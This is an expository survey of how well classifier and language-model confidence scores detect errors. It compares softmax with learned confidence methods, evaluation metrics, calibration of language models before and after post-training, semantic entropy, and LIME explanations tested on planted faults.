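
Researchers have proposed many alternatives to softmax confidence but have rarely tested them all on the same task. Jaeger and colleagues describe four research fields that all aim to catch a classifier's errors but measure success differently. Studies of misclassification detection mostly report failure AUROC, while those of selective classification often report the error rate at a chosen coverage. Work on predictive uncertainty tends to use log loss or the Brier score, which combine ranking with calibration. Out-of-distribution detection studies measure how well a score separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

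Testing whether a detector can separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs is a poor way to measure how well it finds errors. Suppose a classifier that sorts photographs into apes and bears mistakes an ordinary photograph of a bear for an ape. Flagging this photograph lowers the detector's score, because the photograph is familiar. Accepting a photograph of an unfamiliar kind of ape can also lower the score, even if the classifier labels it correctly.

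Jaeger and colleagues therefore compared scores from all four fields by how well they ranked a classifier's correct predictions above its wrong ones. They used six image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers, wildlife photographs, tissue slides that may contain tumours, and a selection from ImageNet. They tested the scores on new images from the same source and under several kinds of distribution shift.

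| Shift | Example | Can the classifier be right? |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | CIFAR images with blur or noise (15 types, five strengths) | Yes |
| New varieties or sources | Tissue slides from another hospital | Yes |
| New classes, similar context | CIFAR-100 images shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier | No |
| New classes, different context | House numbers shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier | No |

The simplest scores in the comparison were the largest softmax value, the entropy of the softmax values and the largest logit. Other scores averaged the model's outputs over 50 passes of Monte Carlo dropout. DeepGamblers trains the classifier with an extra output for abstaining, and a method by DeVries and Taylor trains it to output a confidence score alongside its prediction. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's activations lie from those of the training classes, accounting for the spread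 of the training activations. The comparison also included ConfidNet, the best-known method for learning confidence with a second network.

### Learned confidence and trust scores

When a classifier is wrong, its softmax confidence is the probability it assigned to a wrong class. Corbière and colleagues, who introduced ConfidNet in 2019, wanted to use the true class probability instead, which is the softmax value of the correct class. Suppose a network gives an image 0.55 for cat, 0.40 for fox and 0.05 for dog. The softmax confidence is 0.55 whichever animal the image shows, but the true class probability is 0.55 if it shows a cat and 0.40 if it shows a fox. A true class probability above 0.5 guarantees a right answer, because no other class can have a higher probability.

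Nobody knows the correct class of a new image, so ConfidNet estimates this probability from the activations in the classifier's second-to-last layer. It learns to do this from the classifier's training images. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* that an accurate classifier may get almost all of these images right, which leaves ConfidNet few errors to learn from.

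In 2018, Jiang and colleagues proposed the trust score, which compares distances between activations. It divides the distance to the nearest training image of any other class by the distance to the nearest training image of the predicted class. For an image the network calls a cat, if the nearest training image of a cat is 2 units away and the nearest of any other animal is 6 units away, the trust score is 3. A score below 1 means the nearest training image belongs to a different class than the predicted one. The score is useful only if the network's activations group images by class.

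### Choosing a metric

Failure AUROC can favour a less accurate classifier, and the area under the risk-coverage curve has a different problem. Three example models illustrate both problems. Each makes ten predictions, ranked from most confident (1) to least confident (10).

| | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the wrong predictions | 1, 10 | 1, 8, 9, 10 | 4, 5, 7 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% | 70% |
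| Failure AUROC | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Area under the risk-coverage curve | 0.303 | 0.358 | 0.242 |
| Generalised area | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Model D makes the same errors as Model C and two more, so it is worse. Its failure AUROC is still higher because the two extra errors have low confidence and are easy to rank.

The area under the risk-coverage curve is the average of the error rates at the ten coverages. For Model C, these rates are 1/1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/9, then 2/10, so the area is 0.303. The area correctly ranks Model D behind Model C.

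But it also places Model E ahead of Model C, although Model E is less accurate and ranks its errors slightly worse. Model C's most confident prediction is wrong, and that error accounts for 0.293 of its area of 0.303. The error counts at every coverage, and at low coverage few other predictions dilute it. An error at rank 10 adds only 0.01.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) correct this in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. Their generalised risk divides the number of errors kept by the number of all predictions, including those set aside. For Model C it is 1/10 at the first nine steps and 2/10 at the last, which gives an average of 0.11. An error at the top now counts ten times as much as one at the bottom, instead of 29 times. In a large test set, the generalised area is

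(1 − failure AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

This is half the chance that, of two randomly drawn predictions, either both are wrong or only one is wrong and it has the higher confidence. Raising either accuracy or failure AUROC while holding the other fixed always improves it. Three of the four researchers who recommended the ordinary area in 2022 also worked on this paper, which corrects that advice.

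The problem occurs with real data. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that the ordinary area rated one score above another despite its lower accuracy and worse ranking. The difference came from a few very confident errors, out of several hundred, on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled. A few bad labels can therefore strongly affect the ordinary area.

The generalised area isn't the right measure for every purpose. A hospital that accepts only the most confident tenth of predictions should care a great deal about errors among those predictions. Traub and colleagues accept that the error rate among accepted predictions is the right number to give a patient once the cut-off is fixed, but they object to averaging it over all cut-offs.

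### Softmax against its rivals

Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no method from the literature beat softmax confidence across a realistic range of failures. They reported that softmax was best or close to best on all the familiar test sets and under every shift where the correct class was still available. They count both the ordinary softmax value and its average over dropout passes as softmax baselines. The averaged version was often the better of the two, but it needs 50 passes per image.

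The original analysis used the ordinary area, so its conclusion might have depended on that measure's flaws. Traub and colleagues repeated the analysis with the generalised area and 13 scores. The top three scores changed on five of the six datasets, but still no score consistently beat softmax. These are some of their results for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, given as generalised areas multiplied by 1,000, where lower is better.

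| Test images | Softmax | Softmax with dropout | Largest logit | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 54.6 | 53.1 | 65.6 | 57.5 |
| New varieties | 150 | 146 | 155 | 154 |
| Corrupted | 187 | 176 | 200 | 192 |
| New classes, CIFAR-10 | 210 | 210 | 213 | 214 |
| New classes, Tiny ImageNet | 203 | 202 | 195 | 200 |

The values for new classes are high partly because about 60% of the predictions in those two tests are wrong by definition, so even a perfect confidence score would get about 180.

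ConfidNet's results also show why the choice of metric matters. Jaeger and colleagues reproduced Corbière and colleagues' finding that ConfidNet had a better failure AUROC than softmax with dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and softmax with dropout scored better on both datasets when the metric took accuracy into account. ConfidNet did much worse than plain softmax on the wildlife photographs, with an ordinary area of 0.143 against 0.062.

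The tissue slides are an exception to the overall result. On slides from familiar hospitals, the DeepGamblers abstention score and ConfidNet had ordinary areas of 0.0041 and 0.0050, better than plain softmax (0.0101) and softmax with dropout (0.0069). On slides from another hospital, ConfidNet was still slightly better than plain softmax (0.132 against 0.143), but the DeepGamblers score, which a developer would have chosen over ConfidNet based on the familiar slides, was much worse than both at 0.218.

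Jaeger and colleagues also tested whether separating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty helps in practice. With Monte Carlo dropout, the measure of epistemic uncertainty was not consistently better than the measure of aleatoric uncertainty at detecting images from new classes. It should have been relatively good at this, because the training data had no examples of those classes.

### New classes and rounding errors

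Softmax confidence no longer performs best when images come from classes absent from the training data. One likely reason is that softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Two-class logits of 12 and 10 give the same confidence, 0.88, as logits of 2 and 0. An unfamiliar object may produce weak responses for every class, so the largest logit would be low, but softmax confidence could still be high.

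However, the advantage of other scores is fairly small and depends on the new classes. In the CIFAR-100 results, the largest logit beat softmax on Tiny ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. Jaeger and colleagues also compared softmax with the Mahalanobis distance, then the leading method for detecting unfamiliar images, using a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-100. The figures are ordinary areas multiplied by 1,000.

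| Test images | Softmax | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| New varieties | 70.0 | 158 |
| Corrupted | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| New classes, CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes, Tiny ImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| New classes, house numbers | 456 | 470 |

The Mahalanobis distance makes sense if most of the troublesome inputs belong to unknown classes. If they are more likely to be blurred images or new varieties of known classes, switching from softmax would let more errors through. Someone who doesn't know which shift to expect probably has more to lose than to gain by switching.

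The transformer usually had a lower area than the convolutional networks, but this was because it was more accurate. It ranked its correct predictions above its wrong ones about as well as the convolutional networks ranked theirs. So a stronger pretrained model can make fewer errors without making the remaining ones easier to detect.

Rounding also makes softmax confidence from such accurate models less useful. When one logit is far above the others, the usual 32-bit precision rounds the softmax value to exactly 1, so many predictions get the same confidence and can't be ranked against each other. Jaeger and colleagues found rounding errors in 82% of cases for the transformer on CIFAR-10. Moving to 64-bit precision raised its failure AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95, a larger gain than most new confidence methods offer. They suggest that temperature scaling before the softmax would also help, because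 smaller logits are less likely to produce values that round to 1. Researchers who compare a new score with 32-bit softmax may therefore be beating a baseline weakened by rounding.

### Medical images

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* reached a similar conclusion with a different metric. It compared nine scores on colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal CT scans, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and retinal photographs. The scores included softmax, ConfidNet, the trust score, ensembles of three networks and several Bayesian approximations. To keep differences in accuracy from affecting the comparison, it used failure AUROC and the share of errors missed when 20% of correct predictions are wrongly flagged.

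The study also trained every network with dropout. Earlier studies had sometimes compared Monte Carlo dropout with a softmax baseline from a network trained without dropout, so any advantage might have come from training with dropout rather than from averaging over forward passes.

No score consistently beat softmax. Ensembles were more accurate than single networks on every dataset (e.g. 0.682 against 0.663 on kidney cells), but they were not consistently better at ranking errors. The trust score did well on some datasets but poorly on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the network's activations separated the classes less clearly. Most of the scores had done well in earlier tests of calibration or of detecting unfamiliar inputs, but this did not carry over to finding errors. Tests with two other network designs gave the same result for the scores that took little enough computation to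 include.

The breast ultrasound result deserves less weight than the others. The dataset has 780 images, a fifth of them used for testing, and the softmax network classified 74% of the test images correctly. That leaves about 40 errors, so only a large difference between two scores would be convincing.

Softmax ranked first more because the other scores were weak than because it detected failures well. Its failure AUROC was above 0.75 on every dataset, much better than chance, but on most datasets it still missed a large share of the errors at the 20% false alarm rate. If a hospital sent only the low-confidence scans to a radiologist, some confident but wrong readings would go unreviewed.

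### When better calibration makes errors harder to find

Rescaling confidence does little to help find errors. Zhu and colleagues found that changing training to improve calibration can make errors harder to find.

They tested several such methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Label smoothing trains the network towards softened targets, such as 0.9 for the correct class with the rest shared among the others. Mixup trains it on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportions. Focal loss gives less weight to examples the network already gets right with high confidence. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, the damage to failure detection varied considerably between methods. Mixup lowered the ECE from 4.14% to 2.97% but also lowered failure AUROC from 0.908 to 0.869. Label smoothing lowered failure AUROC to 0.819. Focal loss lowered the ECE to 1.60% and left failure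 AUROC almost unchanged at 0.907.

Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that these methods reduce overconfidence by lowering the confidence of correct predictions as well as wrong ones. This can make an overconfident network better calibrated on average, but many correct predictions then fall into the same confidence range as the wrong ones, and no cut-off separates them well. Their measurements support this. Mixup and label smoothing improved overall ECE but worsened the calibration error of the correct predictions. Label smoothing also increased the overlap between the confidences of right and wrong predictions.

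Temperature scaling did not help either. Choosing the temperature on held-out images made failure prediction slightly worse. Even choosing it on the test images, which nobody could do in practice, gave only a negligible improvement.

On CIFAR-100, mixup reduced the ordinary area under the risk-coverage curve for three of the four networks, mainly because it made the classifier more accurate. For two of those three, failure AUROC fell slightly. In such cases, a system with mixup might still let fewer errors through, so "harmful for failure prediction" is too strong if it means harmful for the system as a whole.

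*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) extends the finding to methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, many of which also made a classifier's errors on familiar inputs harder to detect. Both papers recommend training the network to reach a flat minimum, a setting of the weights where small changes barely affect the training loss. The reasoning is that a correct prediction with a wide margin over the other classes should stay correct when the weights change slightly, so networks at flat minima should show larger gaps in confidence between right and wrong predictions. Zhu and colleagues report that combining two such techniques gave the best failure prediction in their tests.

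They also name two earlier training methods that beat the softmax baseline. One, CRL, trains the network to be more confident on images it has often classified correctly during training. Neither Jaeger and colleagues nor *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* included CRL or the flat-minimum techniques, so their results don't rule out an improvement from better training. These methods still use the largest softmax value as the confidence score, but they change the network that produces it.

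### Segmentation

A segmentation network labels every pixel of an image, for example as road, car or pedestrian. Each pixel has its own softmax confidence, but a driving system has to decide whether to trust whole regions, so it needs to combine many pixel confidences into one score. Averaging them is simple, but it tends to give small regions low scores whether they are right or wrong. Pixels near an edge usually have low confidence even when the region is correct, and a small region consists mostly of these pixels.

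MetaSeg, an earlier method, instead learns to predict whether a region is a failure from features such as the region's size and how widely its pixels' softmax values are spread across classes. *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests an adapted version with three segmentation networks on 1,306 street scenes, including scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. A region counts as a failure only if it doesn't overlap any true region of the same class, so a pedestrian whose outline is wrong but roughly in the right place is not a failure.

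They compared MetaSeg with a simpler base predictor that also estimates each region's probability of failure from its size, shape, pixel probabilities and predicted class. For each method, they set aside the 10% of regions in each image that it ranked riskiest. For one network on ordinary street scenes, MetaSeg had the higher failure AUROC (0.842 against 0.838), but 24.7% of its remaining regions were failures, compared with 24.5% for the base predictor. These rates are averaged over images and count every region equally, whatever its size. Each image had about 97 regions on average, so many of the failures were presumably tiny.

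The difference is small, but it shows that a higher failure AUROC does not always mean fewer failures among the regions kept. AUROC depends on the whole ranking, but only the order around the cut-off affects which regions are kept. Kang and colleagues also pooled all regions to calculate AUROC, which gives more weight to images with many regions.

MetaSeg looked much better when compared with the entropy of the base predictor's failure probability. It kept fewer failures in all twelve combinations of network and image set, by 1.7 percentage points in the example above. But entropy is a strange choice for this job because it is highest at a failure probability of 0.5 and is the same at 0.95 as at 0.05. Ranking by entropy therefore keeps regions that are almost certainly wrong and sets aside doubtful ones. Ranking directly by the failure probability avoids this problem, and MetaSeg showed no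 clear advantage over that ranking.

The base predictor left useful information in its input features unused. Kang and colleagues trained new models on its probability and all 37 of its input features, and for all three networks these predicted failures better than models given the probability alone. The new models also improved the choice of which regions to keep, but this was measured by how accurate the base predictor's probabilities were on the kept regions, not by how few of those regions were failures. Both MetaSeg and the base predictor are trained on labelled failures and use features beyond softmax, so comparing them doesn't show whether a well-chosen average of pixel confidences would have done as well.

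## Confidence reported by language models against their error rates

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it has a softmax probability for each token but none for the whole answer. Scoring the answer is similar to scoring a region in image segmentation, where a network has thousands of pixel confidences but needs one score.

### The probability of a string

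Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability that the model would write that exact string. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France writes "Paris" with probability 0.40, "It's Paris" with 0.35, "The capital of France is Paris" with 0.20 and something else with 0.05. The model names Paris 95% of the time, even though no single string has a probability above 0.40.

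The product of the token probabilities also shrinks as an answer gets longer, though the longer answer may be no more uncertain. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, and twenty give 0.12. Researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.9 in both cases. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use this correction in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* but concede that it has little theoretical justification.

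Even the 95% measures only how often the model gives a particular answer. If the training texts repeat a popular misconception, a model may repeat it with a probability close to 1.

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording, because the answer is a single letter. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that the probabilities a model with 52 billion weights assigned to the letters were well calibrated on a wide range of such questions. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration considerably worse.

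### Asking the model about its own answer

To measure a model's confidence in its free-text answers, Kadavath and colleagues sampled an answer, showed it to the model with the question, and asked whether it was (A) true or (B) false. They called the probability the model gave to "A" P(True). With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly stayed near 0.5. Adding examples mainly improved calibration and did less to rank right answers above wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own attempts also helped, though less for code and mathematics than for short answers.

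Language models seem to have particular difficulty judging their own answers. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could tell right answers from wrong ones more easily when the answers came from smaller models than when they were the model's own.

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence, as a number from 0 to 100 or in words. In *VITAB-A*, for example, Alqurnawi, Biswas and colleagues (2026) use six levels from "very uncertain" to "very certain" and convert them to numbers between 0 and 1. This works even when a company doesn't release its model's token probabilities. But the stated confidence is generated text, and nothing ensures that it is calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) caution that it may partly reflect the wording of the prompt.

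### Ten samples and three meanings

One can also ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers, group those with the same meaning, and calculate the entropy of the groups, which they call semantic entropy. Two answers are grouped together if a second language model judges that each implies the other in the context of the question.

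Suppose we ask when a bridge opened. Six answers say 1932 in various wordings, three say 1934 and one says 1929. Using the share of samples in each group, the semantic entropy in nats is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The entropy would be zero if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if they gave ten different years. Without the grouping step, ten different wordings of "1932" would also score 2.30. Another version of the method weights the groups by the probabilities of their strings and performs about as well.

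Plain agreement, the share of samples in the largest group, is 0.6 here. It would still be 0.6 if the other four answers named four different years, but the semantic entropy would rise to 1.23. Semantic entropy is not an error probability. Agreement lies between 0 and 1, like a probability, but ten samples give only a rough estimate of it. If the model outputs 1932 in 60% of all possible samples, the share in a set of ten will typically be off by about 15 percentage points.

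Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions with six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its average failure AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for the entropy of the strings and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's activations. The classifier got worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. The models date from 2023, and P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the ranking may be different for newer models.

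The method cannot detect an error that the model makes every time. If all ten answers are 1934 but the bridge opened in 1932, the semantic entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with the random seed. The method can also group answers incorrectly. When they asked for the launch date of a British broadcaster's digital service, some answers were 1998 and others were 1 October 1998. The method treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

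*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) argues that semantic entropy is unreliable by itself, because small changes to a model can shift its string probabilities considerably. Semantic entropy can also be calculated by counting samples instead of using those probabilities, but a large shift would change the counts too.

### Before and after post-training

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. They then turn it into an assistant with post-training. This usually includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer.

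OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the model's confidence with its accuracy before and after post-training, using part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The base model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, but the post-trained model's matched much less well. Kadavath and colleagues had already found the same in a model trained with RLHF.

The different training goals could explain this. Next-token training minimizes log loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones, while reinforcement learning rewards good answers. If option A is right on 70% of some group of questions, a model earns the most reward by always choosing A, so training pushes the model's probability for A from 0.7 towards 1 while its accuracy stays at 70%.

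Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected their RLHF model's calibration with temperature scaling, and a single temperature of 2.5 worked on three different tests, as expected if the training had mostly made the probabilities more extreme. They warn that heavier reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no single temperature can correct.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found a similar pattern in free text, using confidence over meanings instead of strings. Base models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first, even those with a billion weights or fewer. The base Mistral 7B and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a version with additional training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Fine-tuning on examples also uses log loss, so this fits the explanation. But such fine-tuning can still harm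 calibration. On MMLU, the 33-billion-weight Llama 1 had 58% average confidence and 58% accuracy, while Vicuna, a version fine-tuned on chat transcripts, had 76% average confidence and 59% accuracy.

Calibration also varied widely between models of the same period. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 was right on 93% of the medical licensing questions where its answers had an average probability of 0.96. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time when its answers had a similar probability.

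### Accuracy and calibration error in recent models

Recent tests mostly use the confidence that models state. In Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, models give a confidence with every answer. Its calibration error is the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked the questions and answer key, corrected many mistakes, and tested models on the original and corrected versions. All values are percentages or percentage points.

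| Model | Accuracy, original | Calibration error, original | Accuracy, corrected | Calibration error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 56 | 48.2 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 40 | 46.8 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 45 | 43.3 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 55 | 38.8 | 46 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 66 | 38.2 | 57 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 | 56 | 36.4 | 46 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 73 | 29.0 | 63 |

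Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, but its calibration error was far higher than that of Claude Opus 4.6. Correcting mistakes in the exam lowered every model's calibration error by 7 to 10 points, so some of the apparent overconfidence came from those mistakes. On the questions whose text or answer changed, Opus 4.6's calibration error fell from 59 to 27.

An error of 32 points is still large, but the exam excluded questions that leading models of the time could answer, which favours questions where a plausible answer is wrong. I wouldn't expect gaps of this size on ordinary questions.

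Results are milder on ConfidenceBench, a set of 200 unpublished four-option multiple-choice questions. They cover spatial reasoning, calculation, the exact words of well-known books, and facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. A random guess with a stated confidence of 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored best, at 0.103 each. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

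ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also reflects accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so stating 82.7% for every answer would have given it about 0.143. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time, and the same trick would have scored 0.208. By this comparison, the volunteer's confidence was considerably more informative than Gemini's, although one volunteer is obviously not much of a human baseline.

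More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high. The best models were underconfident on the unknowable questions, where they tended to report 25% confidence but guessed right more than 25% of the time.

Newer models' calibration has varied with the task. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question answering by AI agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the clean condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), however, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was only 0.1 points above its accuracy, while Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points. Several models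 tested a month earlier had been overconfident by more than 20 points.

An average gap near zero can hide errors that cancel out. Confidence also differed only weakly between correct and incorrect portraits, by at most 12.4 points on the study's measure. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found a similar dependence on the task. GPT-5.4 had an ECE of 0.033 on multiple-choice questions about future findings, but every model had an ECE between 0.16 and 0.31 when judging whether an advance was feasible. Good calibration on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on another. All these studies compare confidence with outcomes, whereas Dai and colleagues could compare it with exact probabilities.

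### Scoring that rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, give a statistical account of hallucinations, which they define as plausible but false statements.

Their argument begins with base models. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer the ones it hasn't seen. The share of these facts that appear exactly once in the training data is a good estimate of the share missing from it. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This assumes the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the training text on average. Next-token training encourages calibration, because a miscalibrated model could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities. A model can avoid errors by answering "I don't know", but it then no longer matches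 the text it learned from.

Post-training could teach models to abstain, but most benchmarks discourage it. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 points by guessing and none by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score this way.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9 the penalty is 9, so an answer with probability p of being right is worth p − 9(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 0.9. For t = 0.75 the penalty should be 3, though the paper prints 2. It also proposes adding such targets to established benchmarks, because separate hallucination tests would have little influence compared with those benchmarks.

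*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees with Kalai and colleagues about the incentive and adds that human feedback can reward confident answers whether or not they are right. But it argues that fundamental limits and imperfect data guarantee some hallucination, whereas Kalai and colleagues consider hallucination inevitable only for base models. They point out that a system could answer a fixed list of questions and say "I don't know" to everything else. This shows that hallucination is avoidable in principle, though such a system would be of little use.

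The incentive argument also explains guessing better than it explains stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a model's accuracy is the same whether it marks a guess 30% or 95%, so right-or-wrong scoring doesn't reward either figure over the other. The overstatement needs another explanation, and a preference for confident-sounding answers in human feedback seems more likely. A penalty for wrong answers also helps only if the model's confidence is higher for its correct guesses than for its wrong ones.

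### Training that rewards calibrated confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) builds the confidence into the reward. The model gives an answer and a confidence c, and its reward is

y − (c − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability q of being right, the expected reward is q² − (c − q)². The best confidence to state is therefore q, and the reward is then q², so it still pays to choose the answer most likely to be right.

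Log loss would not work as well here. An honest answer with q = 0.5 would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is lower than the reward of 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. The paper reports that its reward improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

Kadavath and colleagues had earlier trained a model to predict, before answering, whether it would answer a question correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each question and trained the model on the share that were right. The table compares training on trivia alone with training on the first four tasks together. AUROC here measures how well the prediction separates questions the model usually gets right from the rest.

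| Task | Trivia only: AUROC | Trivia only: Brier score | Four tasks: AUROC | Four tasks: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Completing a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics (never trained on) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

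The model's ability to rank questions by how likely it was to answer them correctly carried over to new tasks better than its calibration did. After training on trivia alone, it ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its Brier score on them was poor because its probabilities were badly calibrated. Broader training improved every score, including those for school mathematics, but it changed the model from mostly underconfident to overconfident on that task.

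### Long tasks

In a long task, one early mistake can ruin everything after it. If a task has 20 steps, a model gets each step right 98% of the time, and any error is fatal, the chance of a correct result is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, assuming the errors are independent. A model's confidence in each step could therefore be perfectly calibrated and still be a poor guide to whether the final result is right.

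Averaging token probabilities hides a mistake at a single token. If 99 of 100 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the mistaken one has 0.30, their geometric mean is 0.978, barely lower than the 0.99 it would be without the mistake. The tokens after a mistake can also have high probabilities, because the model conditions each one on the text so far, including the mistake.

One remedy is to check a long text claim by claim. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, they generated questions it might answer, sampled three new answers to each question, and calculated the semantic entropy of those answers and the original claim. This detected false claims better overall than asking GPT-4 whether each was true, though a variant of P(True) did slightly better when the most doubtful 20% of claims were excluded.

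*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), which argues that errors snowball faster in larger models, compares each claim with 25 fresh responses to the same prompt. Each response supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither, and the score is the entropy of the distribution across these three groups. The entropy is therefore zero whether all 25 responses support the claim or all 25 contradict it. The share of supporting responses would distinguish the two cases, but neither score can detect a mistake that nearly every response repeats.

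There is still little evidence about how well models' confidence in the final result of long work matches their success. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) compared a model's stated chance of solving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis with its actual results. The model gave an average chance of 62% but solved only nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time.

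The stated chances still ranked the conjectures usefully, with an AUROC of 0.714. The 26 conjectures with a stated chance of at least 70% included six of the nine that were solved, so someone who tried only that 30% of the list would have found two thirds of the successes. The AUROC is very uncertain because there were only nine successes, but the stated chances were clearly far too high.

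## Planted faults and people who read explanations

A program can sort predictions by their confidence scores, but a person usually has to look at an explanation and decide whether it seems wrong. Researchers therefore test explanations by planting a known fault in a model and checking whether the explanations reveal it. Some experiments compare the explanations directly, and others ask people to judge the model or its answers.

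### Two newsgroup classifiers and a wolf detector

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME with several groups of people. LIME estimates how much each word or image patch contributed to a prediction. In one experiment, they asked online workers which of two classifiers would be better in the real world at telling posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One relied on accidental cues, such as the word "Posting". The researchers trained the other after removing many of these cues by hand.

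| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who looked only at held-out accuracy would have picked the worse classifier. The workers saw six posts, with up to six highlighted words from each classifier, and were generally good at picking the better classifier. They did best when an algorithm chose posts that together covered the most influential words. Each of the four settings had 100 workers and included some kind of explanation, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the explanations added. However, Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many mistakes on the same collection of posts without noticing the problem.

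Other workers repaired the original classifier. Ten people each read ten explanations and marked words that seemed irrelevant, and the researchers retrained the classifier without those words. After two more rounds with new people, accuracy on the web pages had improved. Each round took a worker less than four minutes on average.

In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight of the predictions were right, and the two errors were a husky in snow labelled a wolf and a wolf without snow labelled a husky. The students answered questions about the classifier, saw the same ten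 photographs with LIME explanations, and answered again.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

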